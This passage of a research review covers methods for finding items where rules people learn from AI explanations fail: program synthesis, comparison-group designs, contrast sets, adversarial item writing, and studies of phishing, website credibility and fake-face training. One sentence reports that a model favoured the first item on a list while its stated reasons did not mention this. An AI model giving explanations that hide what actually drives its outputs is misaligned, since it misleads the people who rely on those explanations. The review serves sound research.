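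A taught rule may well rely on a single cue, like trusting any site with a padlock. The language model may also be slow to propose such a rule because, as Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge, it favours theories that are common in its training data. The winning theory from the first human run couldn't describe every single-cue rule either. When its power is positive, it gives the most weight to the expert with the highest stated accuracy, so it doesn't fit someone who follows only a less accurate expert.

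An investigator could compensate by starting the search with one single-cue program for each cue that recipients or explanations mention. AutoCog requires starting theories anyway, but nobody has tested whether these programs would help it find taught rules.

The system has two other limits when used with explanations. It verifies that a program runs and predicts the data, but not that the program does what the description says, so somebody has to read the code. It also calculates error from the share of all participants who chose an option, which can hide differences between individuals. If half the recipients follow the padlock and half follow the spelling, a well-spelt page without a padlock will split them evenly, just as it would if everyone guessed. The statistics in step 1 can capture these differences, but only if the language model proposes a statistic that measures them.

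### Other ways to write rules as programs

Some methods start from an individual's answers. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid. The researchers gave a language model a correct program for each puzzle and one person's wrong answer. The model suggested small edits to the program, and the researchers kept only edited programs that produced exactly that wrong answer. BUGGY did something similar for subtraction, but it used a list of bugs prepared in advance.

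The method reproduced 49.1% of the wrong answers. About 21% of the reproduced answers came from rules that fitted only some of the examples the person had seen. In one puzzle, a program that selected the rightmost object instead of the rarest one worked on the first two examples and failed on the third. Another 1.7% came from rules that fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test. These cases most closely resemble a taught rule that works on everything its learner has seen.

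Even an entire grid did not always identify a single rule, since a median of two programs reproduced each error. A yes/no decision carries much less information, because many programs will give either answer. The method would therefore need many decisions from each recipient, preferably on items where the candidate rules give different answers.

When several programs fit, an investigator can keep them all and weight them. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many programs that could explain someone's past actions. Their system weights each program by its prior probability and by how well it predicts those actions, allowing for slips. For example, a robot that picks up a toy may be following a program for tidying the bedroom or one for putting toys on chairs. If it then puts the toy on a chair, the second program gains weight. In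 a simple grid world, the system predicted people's next moves as accurately as other people did.

Rules can also take the form of ordinary sentences. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason in words before predicting what share of people would choose each of two options, and rewarded it according to how close its prediction was. In one problem, people chose between a certain $27 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92, and about 71% took the gamble. The model predicted about as well as models trained to give only the numbers. When the researchers replaced people's choices with those of a program that always maximised the average payoff, the model's reasoning changed to match.

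Explanations written in sentences are easier to read than code but harder to test. A program gives a definite prediction for a new item, whereas a model may write a sensible reason even when its prediction doesn't depend on that reason, so an investigator would have to turn the reason into a rule and test the rule separately.

### Choosing between the three routes

| Route | Main cost | What it can miss | Check it needs |
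|---|---|---|---|
| Asking recipients | People's time, and someone to sort their answers | Cues people use without noticing, and differences between what they report and what they do | Change the reported cue and see whether other recipients' answers change |
| Working from explanations, with or without a simulated reader | Little for each explanation, but human decisions to choose or train the reader | Cues people find in the items themselves, and knowledge that makes them ignore an explanation | Compare predicted answers with recipients' answers on separating items |
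| Writing rules as programs | Repeated experiments, computing, and work to describe items in a form programs can use | Features nobody recorded, unusual rules, and differences between people | Read the code, then predict new people's answers to new items |

Running the experiments can be cheap. Jagadish and colleagues paid each participant $0.80, so payments for the first ten studies came to about $200, before fees and computing. Preparing the items may take more work. The products in their experiments consisted of a few numbers, but a social-media post doesn't come with scores for polish or hedging. A program can use those features in a rule only if someone measures them or the program can call a language model to judge them.

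Explanations and self-reports are therefore a sensible place to start, because they can show which features to measure. The program search can then test combinations of features that neither source mentioned. As with any inferred rule, the investigator also needs a comparison with people who never saw the explanations.

The routes will sometimes lead to different rules. Recipients in a text-detection experiment might report that they look for polished writing, while their answers change with the hint even when the post stays the same. To find failures, the investigator should then search for items with misleading hints, because recipients would get those wrong.

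## What counts as a counterexample to a taught rule

Once investigators have inferred a rule, they can work out on paper which items it gets wrong. But a conflict item doesn't show that the explanations did any harm, because people may drop the rule when they see the item, or might have got it wrong anyway. A *confirmed counterexample* has to meet four conditions:

1. The item has a settled answer.
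2. The taught rule applies to the item and gives a different answer.
3. Recipients make the error that the rule predicts.
4. Comparable people who haven't seen the explanations make that error less often.

An apartment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) comes close to meeting all four. In the study, people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with the help of a simple model. Some could see how the model worked. Its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In a pilot, people made a first guess before seeing the model's prediction, and those who had seen these amounts guessed closer to the prediction than others did. The researchers suspect that they had learned the amounts and were using them as a rule.

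This rule overprices apartments that have many bathrooms for their size. One test apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and its true sale price was known. In the first two experiments, people with a model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one, but priced this apartment less accurately. Those who had seen the model's workings did worse on it than those who had seen only its predictions. A learned rule may not have caused these errors, because a third experiment found no harm from seeing the workings, and the researchers attribute the errors to information overload.

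Variations on this example show why each condition is needed.

The same test included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who had seen the model's workings again stayed closer to its high prediction. But nobody ever bought this apartment, so there is no settled answer to measure their error against. Real items can also lack a settled answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people whether an AI had correctly named what was in a photograph. In one set of images, about 63% of the images that people misjudged when given similar photographs to help them had debatable labels.

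Suppose the researchers had asked people to estimate an apartment's monthly rent, and those who had seen the workings overestimated it more often than others. The explanations would have caused an error, but a rule for sale prices doesn't predict rent, so the investigator would have to look for a different rule.

People might also err in the opposite direction from the one the rule predicts. If those who had seen the workings priced the two-bathroom apartment too low, the explanations might have caused the error, but a rule that adds $350,000 per bathroom would not have. A decision with only two options can be wrong in only one way, so the investigator needs separating items to tell which rule produced the error.

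Finally, the apartment might be above a noisy bar that the listing doesn't mention. Everyone would overestimate its price, whether or not they had seen the model's workings, so the error wouldn't help us judge the teaching.

### The difference between two effects

To find out whether the teaching caused an error, investigators can compare the effect of the explanations on agreement items with their effect on conflict items:

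D = (a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀)

As before, *a* and *b* are accuracy on agreement and conflict items. The subscript 1 marks people who saw the explanations and 0 marks people who didn't. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Agreement items, without and with explanations | Conflict items, without and with explanations | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught error | 0.65, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.25 − (−0.40) = 0.65 |
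| Hard items | 0.65, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |
| General harm | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.45 | −0.15 − (−0.15) = 0 |

People with explanations get 80% of the conflict items wrong whether the explanations taught the error or the items are hard, so testing only those people would not distinguish the two cases.

A positive D is not enough either. D is positive for the hard items because the explanations helped with agreement items and did nothing for the hard ones. For a counterexample to be confirmed, accuracy on the conflict item itself must also fall. D then gives evidence about the cause of that fall. If the explanations only tired or distracted people, accuracy would probably fall on both agreement and conflict items, and D would be close to zero.

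People who haven't seen the explanations may also do badly on conflict items because they already follow the rule. For example, many people trusted the padlock before any experiment began. An explainer that repeats such a rule has failed to correct it, but comparing people who saw the explanations with people who didn't won't show that the explainer taught the rule.

Liu and colleagues found that unfamiliar items can be harder even for people without help. They ran three tasks with 1,296 participants each, and gave every participant ten items like those used to train an AI and ten unlike them. In two of the tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release, and the unfamiliar defendants were younger. People who had no AI at any stage were right about 60.9% of the familiar defendants and 55.9% of the unfamiliar ones in one task, and 60.0% and 54.5%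 in the other. In the third task, guessing a profession from a short biography, they did better on the unfamiliar items. A five-point drop among people who had seen explanations would therefore have meant little in the first two tasks.

The photograph study provides real numbers for the formula. The 320 participants saw the AI's label and confidence. Some also saw the three most similar training photographs with that label, as an explanation. An appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* reports participants' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI labels.

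| | AI right, without and with similar photographs | AI wrong, without and with similar photographs | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| General images | 85.6%, 89.3% | 60.8%, 63.3% | 1.1 points |
| Dog breeds | 75.1%, 79.6% | 41.7%, 33.0% | 13.1 points |

A taught rule might be to accept the AI's label if the examples look like the photograph. This rule catches the error when the AI mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, because the examples show a visibly different bird, but misses it when the AI confuses two similar breeds of dog, because the examples still look like the photograph. The figures fit this rule, but the researchers sorted photographs by whether the AI was right and didn't test what people had learned. They estimate that on the usual mix of dog photographs, where the AI is mostly right, the examples gave the highest accuracy of any method, 82.9%.

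The study also can't confirm any single photograph as a counterexample, because only about two people saw each photograph with each kind of explanation. If about half of people get an item right, an investigator needs nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference. Unless the effect is large, it is more practical to test a set of similar items and draw a conclusion about the whole set.

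### Who belongs in the comparison group

The comparison group should have everything the recipients have except the explanations. If recipients also see an AI's answer, the comparison group should see it too.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to work out what had caused hospital patients' acute respiratory failure, using case summaries with laboratory results and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. An ordinary model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations.

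Suppose we treat the ordinary predictions as agreement items and the biased ones as conflict items. Compared with the same predictions alone, the explanations added about 1.5 points to clinicians' accuracy with the ordinary model and 2.3 with the biased one, so D is slightly negative. Comparing clinicians who had predictions and explanations with clinicians who had no AI instead gives a D of 4.4 − (−9.1), or 13.5 points, which makes the explanations look harmful because it includes the effect of the predictions. The biased predictions lowered accuracy, and the explanations didn't reverse the loss, even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

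*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* separates the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing the AI's help in stages. On visual puzzles, a language model's explanations did not improve accuracy beyond the effect of its answer, unlike on the law-school questions described earlier.

Random assignment must also be by person, not by item. If each person sees explanations for a random half of the items, someone who learns a faulty rule from them will apply it to the other half as well. Accuracy on conflict items might then be 0.20 both with and without an explanation on the screen, and errors caused by the explanations would seem to be caused by the difficulty of the items.

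In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) prove that randomising individual decisions gives a biased estimate if results steadily improve or worsen with each assisted decision. In their review, only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes in behaviour. They define a *skilling effect* as the average result for people who had help until a certain point and then lost it, minus the average at the same point for people who never had it. An investigator could calculate this separately for agreement and conflict items. A negative effect on conflict items alone would suggest that people kept using a faulty rule after the explanations stopped.

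Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the effect with a trial in which some people always have help, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. The design needs more people than a simple two-group comparison, but it can also show whether help becomes more or less useful with practice.

### Matched pairs

Agreement and conflict items may differ in many ways besides the cue. For example, scam pages with a padlock might come from more skilful criminals than scam pages without one, and so be more convincing in every respect. A *matched pair* avoids this problem because its two items differ only in the cue.

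| | Padlock | No padlock |
|---|---|---|
| Real bank page | Agreement item | Conflict item |
| Scam page | Conflict item | Agreement item |

Adding a padlock to a scam page turns an agreement item into a conflict item without changing the correct answer. If people trust the page more with the padlock, they are using the padlock as a cue. If the padlock increases trust more among people who saw the explanations, the explanations strengthened their reliance on that cue.

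A counterexample can also keep the cue and change the correct answer, as when someone copies a real bank page that has a padlock and alters the address. The language researchers Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested models this way in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They had experts make small edits to test items from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. For example, a true sentence about two dogs in a photograph becomes false if "two" becomes "three". The edited versions of an item are its *contrast set*. The edits were meant to preserve any accidental cues in the original, so a model that relied on those cues would give the old answer and be wrong.

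Models of the time scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items. On the dataset of sentences about photographs, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and the model got every version of an item right only 30.1% of the time. This last measure is less suitable for people, because someone who sees both versions may notice what changed and guess the purpose of the test. An investigator can avoid this by giving the two versions to different people.

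Edits can change more than intended. One edit reversed a film review's verdict by rewriting several phrases, so a reader's new answer wouldn't show which phrase mattered. Adding typos to an AI-written post makes it less polished, but may also make it harder to read. Removing the padlock from a bank's page may make people suspect a trick.

An edit can also make an item harder. To check for this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that their teammates had edited. Their scores fell by three points or less on three datasets, but by 6.8 points on the fourth, which asks what or whom a phrase refers to. Part of the model's 15.1-point drop on that dataset may therefore reflect harder questions. Gardner and colleagues advise against introducing new challenges, yet some of their edits to another dataset added steps of reasoning. They report no human test for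 that dataset.

The formula for D removes the effect of extra difficulty only if that difficulty lowers the scores of people with and without explanations by the same number of points. As a further check, an investigator can make an edit of similar size that leaves the cue unchanged. If this edit changes people's answers as much as editing the cue did, the cue probably isn't responsible.

Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can show that a model fails but not that it is right, because nobody can write every possible edit. Matched pairs have the same limit when used to test people.

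### Hard cases

A rule can be right for most people and wrong for a few. Suppose an explainer teaches employees that they needn't file a tax return if their employer deducts tax from their pay. This is wrong for an employee who also rents out a flat. The item has to include the person's circumstances, because "Does an employee have to file?" has no settled answer without them. If the item mentions the flat, the landlord's case can be a confirmed counterexample, however rare landlords are. Whether the case is realistic enough to matter is a separate question.

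An item can also be a counterexample for only some recipients. If explanations lower novices' accuracy on an item from 0.60 to 0.20 and raise experts' from 0.60 to 1.00, a group with equal numbers of each will show no change, but the item is still a counterexample for novices. Investigators should choose such subgroups before seeing the results, since some subgroup will usually look worse by chance. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, average accuracy barely changed. An exploratory analysis found that 30% of people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI, and that the share was lower among those who saw explanations written to persuade. This suggests that an average can hide harm to the people best able to correct the AI.

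If recipients notice the exception and drop the rule, they don't make the predicted error, so the item is a conflict item but not a confirmed counterexample. Whether they notice can depend on how the item is presented. In a fourth apartment experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't see the message, those who had seen the model's workings stayed closer to its overly high predictions than those who hadn't. The researchers found no significant difference among participants who did see it. An investigator should therefore include such a warning only if people will see it in ordinary use. Order matters too, because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake. For this reason, the researchers always showed the unusual apartments last in the first experiments.

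People can seem to notice an exception when they haven't. In one of the tasks with defendants, participants' answers matched the AI's wrong predictions less often for unfamiliar defendants than for familiar ones, as if they had realised that the AI was unreliable for the unfamiliar ones. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among people who had never seen the AI's predictions.

A rule may also do harm only in combination with advice. From a series of explanations, people might learn that an AI is reliable on medical questions when it is reliable only on questions about common illnesses. These invented figures show their accuracy on questions about rare illnesses that the AI gets wrong:

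| | No advice | AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the explanations | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Saw the explanations earlier | 0.60 | 0.25 |

A test without the AI would miss the harm, so the item has to include the advice. The investigator also needs all four groups to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the rule.

Liu and colleagues had three of these groups. Some people had no AI at any stage, some trained with explanations and then decided alone, and some trained with explanations and then had live help. In one task, people with live help agreed with the AI's wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants significantly more often than people who had never had the AI or people who had trained with interactive explanations and then decided alone. But no group had live help without the training, so the experiment can't show whether the training made the live help more harmful.

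Rules learned from an AI can also lead people to reject its predictions. In a pilot for the same study, one participant had seen defendants with drug charges who had previously failed to appear in court. When a defendant had a drug charge but had never failed to appear, the participant predicted that the defendant would keep to the terms of release. The researchers give this as an example of people rejecting the AI's predictions because they focused too much on a few learned patterns.

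## Failing items written or chosen by people

People can write items on which a taught rule may fail, or choose them from real cases. Writing an item lets a person change one cue and leave everything else the same, but the item, unlike a real case, may never occur in practice.

No known study has asked writers to mislead people who learned a rule from AI explanations. The protocol below combines steps that researchers have used separately, mostly in tests of language models.

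### A protocol for writers

1. Randomly divide the writers into three groups. One sees the explanations and the suspected rule, another sees only the explanations, and the third sees neither and writes ordinary items for the same task.
2. Ask the writers who saw explanations for items that will mislead a recipient. With each item, they give the correct answer, the evidence for it and the mistake they expect.
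3. Have other people settle the answers without seeing the rule, the explanations or the writer's answer. Drop any item they can't agree on.
4. Test the remaining items on new recipients, a random half of whom have seen the explanations.
5. Test the items that seem to work on a fresh set of recipients, and pay a bonus for those that work both times.

In some tasks, judges can't determine the correct answer. A writer who wants to defeat the polish rule might submit a carefully edited post of their own, or have a language model write one full of mistakes. Either post could fool a judge as well as a recipient, so only a record of how the post was made can show who wrote it.

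In other tasks, judges can remove many bad items. For *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to draft pairs of phishing and legitimate emails for an invented company. Team members labelled each email themselves and noted any that seemed ambiguous. The researchers discarded 23 of 169 emails before analysing participants' answers, some because a supposedly fraudulent sender and link could have been genuine. The timing matters because researchers who discard items after seeing the results can keep the ones that suit them.

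In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid people $0.75 to write five questions about a passage, plus $0.15 for each question that a language model got wrong. If the questions were meant to fool people instead, the easiest way to earn that bonus would be to write impossible items. The bonus should instead depend on how much worse recipients do with the explanations than without them, so that items they would fail either way earn nothing.

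Writers can also earn a bonus by luck. Suppose 20 people with explanations and 20 without them judge each item, and an item passes if the group with explanations gives at least four fewer correct answers. If the explanations make no difference and half of all people get the item right, the item will pass about 13% of the time. Requiring a second pass with new people cuts this to about 2%. If the explanations lower accuracy on an item from 60% to 20%, it would pass both tests about nine times in ten.

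Testing the items will probably cost more than writing them. In this example, 100 items need 4,000 decisions in the first round alone. If each person judges five of these items, mixed with five ordinary ones to make the purpose less obvious, the round needs 800 people.

### Telling writers the rule or hiding it

No known study has compared writers who know a rule that people follow with writers who don't. Three influential studies of language models each gave their writers a different amount of information, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be compared directly.

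In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy and colleagues tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They already suspected the models of using three shortcuts and wanted to find cases where these would fail. The shortcuts are shown here with invented examples.

| The model accepts the second sentence if | First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
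| all its words appear in the first | The lawyer thanked the judge. | The judge thanked the lawyer. |
| it is an unbroken run of words from the first | The nurse near the driver slept. | The driver slept. |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the pilot slept, the guard left. | The pilot slept. |

The researchers wrote templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for nouns and verbs, and a computer filled them in to produce thousands of items. Models of the time, including Google's BERT, did very poorly on items where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Researchers can use templates to test a suspected rule thoroughly, but not to discover a rule that nobody suspects.

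In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace and colleagues showed trivia enthusiasts a model's predictions as they wrote questions, along with the words that had influenced those predictions. The writers reworded their questions until the model failed, while keeping them answerable by people. In live matches, the questions seemed ordinary to human players but stumped the computer systems. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to giving writers the explanations without the rule.

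In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie and colleagues had people use trial and error to write sentences that a model would misjudge. They then trained a stronger model on the results and had writers try again with that one, for three rounds in all. The items became harder and more complex with each round, and training on them improved models' scores on several other tests.

Language models have become far more capable since then, so these items are of little use for studying current ones. Models can still rely on shortcuts, though. In the 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, the model favoured the first show on its list, and its stated reasons didn't mention this.

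Later work also changed how researchers should interpret such failures. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned writers to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions about the same passages. The table shows how often three models, all trained on the same 23,100 questions, gave exactly the right answer.

| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the models' original source | 73.3% | 73.5% | 74.2% |
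| Ordinary questions from the new writers | 32.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Random sample from writers trying to fool BERT | 29.6% | 28.6% | 29.6% |
| Only those that did fool BERT | 0.0% | 7.3% | 7.5% |

The models' scores fell by about 41 points on ordinary questions from new writers, and by only three or four points more on questions from writers trying to fool BERT. Some of the 41-point drop may come from the choice of passages, because the researchers kept only passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT. But without the ordinary questions, they could easily have attributed the whole drop on the questions meant to fool BERT to the writers' skill.

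The third group of writers in the protocol guards against the same mistake. If recipients do as badly on that group's items as on those meant to mislead them, the explanations may fail on almost any new material, and the suspected rule may explain little of the failure.

Writers who know the rule should find it easier to produce conflict items, and they can pair each one with an item that differs only in the cue. Writers who see only the explanations may exploit a rule that the investigators missed. The mistakes they expect recipients to make can also suggest rules to test. For example, if several writers independently expect recipients to trust polished emails, the investigators can test for that rule even if the emails mislead no one.

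A writer who has learned the rule can no longer work from the explanations alone, so a team with few writers should begin by hiding the rule.

### Websites that pass the checklist

Studies of how people judge websites have used real sites as test items. Students often learn to judge a site by features such as its domain name, its references, the author's credentials and the "About" page. The site's owner controls all of these, so an organisation can use them to look neutral or authoritative.

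In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people think aloud as they judged live websites. Ten were historians with doctorates, ten were professional fact checkers and 25 were first-year students at Stanford University. Participants could leave a site and search the web at any time.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional association of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's site has a .org address and an official-looking logo, and its article, by a doctor, has an abstract and references.

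In another task, they judged an article on minimumwage.com, which argues that higher wages would raise food prices and reduce job opportunities. The site names the Employment Policies Institute as its parent and describes it as a non-profit that sponsors nonpartisan research. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both, but neither site discloses this.

| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
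|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score on the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average score on the wage site before any prompt (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |

All the fact checkers considered the Academy more reliable, while 15 of the 25 students chose the College. Half the historians wouldn't choose between them. Participants' comments show which cues they used. Seven historians mentioned the College's references, and one student trusted the site because of "how official it looks".

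The fact checkers spent little time on these features. They left the College's page after 32 seconds on average and searched for what others had written about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Lateral reading takes some skill at searching. One historian tried to investigate the wage site, but her search returned only pages from the organisation behind it.

Both sites would be conflict items for a rule that trusts professional-looking pages with references. They don't meet the conditions for confirmed counterexamples, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to learn the checklist or to go without it. Fact checkers also differ from students in age and occupation, so their method may not account for the whole gap. The checklist can't explain why so many students preferred the College, since the Academy's site also had an official logo. Several students said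 the College's article was better laid out or told them more about bullying.

There is some evidence that students' faulty methods come from teaching. In *Civic Preparation for the Digital Age*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2022) studied how 263 college students judged online sources. Most used ineffective strategies, many of which mirrored advice on college and university websites. Students could have picked up these habits elsewhere, but the resemblance makes this advice worth testing with a comparison group.

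### Phishing emails with few warning signs

Advice on phishing usually lists warning signs, which suggests that an email with several of them is probably fraudulent and an email without them is probably safe. A writer can make this rule fail with a fraudulent email that has few signs or a legitimate one that has many.

Winokur and colleagues tested emails of both kinds. Thirty people first learned nine signs, including urgent language, generic greetings and requests for personal information, and took a short quiz. They then judged the emails without feedback. Across the 146 emails analysed, they recognised 88.8% of the legitimate ones and 74.7% of the phishing ones.

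The researchers counted how many of six features each email had. Each extra feature raised the odds of a correct answer by about 46% for phishing emails and lowered them by about 32% for legitimate ones. If 60% of people recognise a phishing email with one feature, about 82% should recognise a similar one with four.

We would expect this pattern if people counted warning signs, but the study doesn't show that they learned this from the lesson. Everyone took the lesson, and many people have heard the same advice at work. The six features also match the nine signs only loosely. For example, the count includes any link or attachment, while the lesson warned about strange links and suspicious attachments. An email with a low count could still contain a sign that participants had learned, such as a misspelt web address.

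To test this directly, investigators would randomly assign people to take the lesson or not, then show them all fraudulent emails with none of the nine signs. One email might appear to come from a colleague and ask for a harmless-sounding change to a supplier's contact details. If the people who took the lesson trusted these emails more than the others did, the lesson would have taught them that an email without the signs is safe.

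People may also forget or ignore the advice, in which case it can't teach them a faulty rule. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation and ten simulated phishing campaigns. They concluded that the usual training offers limited value.

### Real photographs that look fake

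Research on AI-made faces provides stronger evidence that advice can cause errors, because some studies randomly assigned the advice. The errors occur mainly on real photographs.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, catalogued visible flaws in faces from five image generators. Mismatched lenses or frames appeared in over half of the faces with glasses from the three older generators, but in none from the two newer ones, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. Faces from those two tended to look too perfect instead.

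The researchers randomly assigned 524 people to one generator and one of two kinds of training. General training covered flaws from all five generators, while specific training covered only flaws from the generator the person was tested on. Everyone judged ten single images before training and ten new ones afterwards.

| Accuracy on single images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, general training | 88.0% | 81.2% |
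| Stable Diffusion 3.5, specific training | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5, general training | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5, specific training | 82.0% | 93.9% |

After general training, people in the Stable Diffusion group became worse at recognising real photographs, while their accuracy on the fakes didn't change significantly. If half the images were real and accuracy on the fakes stayed the same, accuracy on the real photographs would have fallen by about 14 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that general training leads people to treat a few common flaws as signs of a fake, but some of these, such as blurred backgrounds and odd-looking hair, also appear in real photographs.

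Both groups saw the same images, so harder photographs in the second test can't explain the difference between the two kinds of training. But each test seems to have included only about five real photographs, so one or two unusual ones could have affected the result considerably. The study had no untrained group. The researchers also didn't separately test fakes without visible flaws, so the study doesn't show whether the advice makes people trust those.

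Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again without reviewing the material, and accuracy hadn't fallen significantly in any group. Most said they still looked for unnatural skin and an overly perfect style. The experiments on AI advice described earlier tested people within a single session, so this result adds evidence that people can remember a taught cue for months.

A study with an untrained comparison group found a similar drawback. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, had 184 people judge 32 faces. Halfway through, a randomly chosen group learned to look for flaws such as smooth skin and uneven earrings, while the others had a five-minute break. The trained group then recognised more of the fakes but also called more of the real faces fake. Real faces that show these flaws are conflict items for someone who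 treats the flaws as proof of a fake.

Training doesn't always reduce trust in real images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson that warned against relying too much on any single cue. Accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, mainly because the share of real images the analysts recognised rose by 14 points. All of them took the lesson, so practice may have contributed. In a larger experiment with 1,200 people, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five ways of teaching participants to recognise fake images. The lessons improved discernment by up to 13 points without reducing trust in real images.

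A list of flaws can therefore make people too suspicious, but how the lesson presents the flaws may matter as much as which ones it includes. Writers trying to defeat such a list should submit real photographs that appear flawed as well as flawless fakes. An investigator who tested only fakes would have missed the harm in both face studies.

### What writers overlook

People who try to mislead a target can settle on a few ideas that work. Kaushik and colleagues found that questions from writers trying to fool a model required numerical reasoning more often than ordinary questions did. Winokur and colleagues had to revise their instructions to ChatGPT when too many phishing emails relied on the same combination of signs. They also spread the emails over 17 workplace themes, such as payroll, travel and deliveries. Investigators could also spread human writers' items over set themes, or reduce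 the bonus for items that resemble earlier ones.

Specialists and lay writers may think of different failures. No known study compares how well the two groups mislead people, but citizen science offers an analogy. *The training–discovery paradox* reports that untrained volunteers made a disproportionate share of the discoveries that didn't depend on the features defining the project's categories. One proposed explanation is that trained people describe something new in terms of a category they already know. Similarly, a security specialist asked for cases where the padlock rule fails might write many variations on certificates and web addresses, while a bank customer might think of a genuine shopping site that never delivers. Knowing the suspected rule could also narrow the range of writers' ideas, which is another reason to hide it from some of them.

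An item that misleads one target may not mislead another. Kaushik and colleagues found that RoBERTa and ELECTRA, trained on the same questions as BERT, also failed on most of the questions that fooled BERT. But when the researchers instead trained RoBERTa on ordinary questions from the new writers, it correctly answered 42.9% of the questions that had fooled BERT, up from 7.3%. A failure may therefore carry over to recipients who saw the same explanations but not to people with other experience of the task.

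People also differ in which cues they can use. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied people with exceptional face-recognition skills in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Without training, these people recognised 41% of fake faces, while others recognised about 30%. Five minutes of training on visible flaws helped both groups about equally, which suggests that the skilled group had been relying on something other than flaws. A fake without flaws might therefore fool most trained viewers but not the skilled group.

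Susceptibility varies in ordinary work too. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. Clicking on one email predicted clicking on the next more strongly when the two used similar persuasion tactics. An investigator who tested items on a handful of volunteers could therefore mistake an email that fools a few susceptible people for one that defeats the rule.

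Revising an explainer to pass the items that writers made it fail can make it worse on other items. Kaushik and colleagues found that, compared with models trained on ordinary questions, models trained on questions written to fool a model usually did better on other questions of that kind but worse on 12 other varied datasets. A developer who revises an explainer this way should also test it on a random sample of the cases people will face.

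## Failing items found by machine search

People can write only so many items, and other people must test each one. A simulated reader takes little compute to run, so a program can use one to screen hundreds of thousands of items and send only the most promising to people. Researchers have used models of human choice to select texts, plan rewards and write exam questions. No known study has used such a model to search for items on which a rule learned from explanations fails.

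### What the program looks for

Let *q*₁ be the probability, according to a simulated reader, that someone who has seen the explanations answers an item correctly. Shu and colleagues based their reward on the same probability, but they kept the post fixed and trained the explainer to raise it. A search for failing items keeps the explainer fixed and varies the item:

among realistic items with settled answers, find the item *x* that minimises *q*₁(*x*)

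If the program were not restricted to realistic items with settled answers, it could succeed by finding items that nobody can answer or whose recorded answers are wrong.

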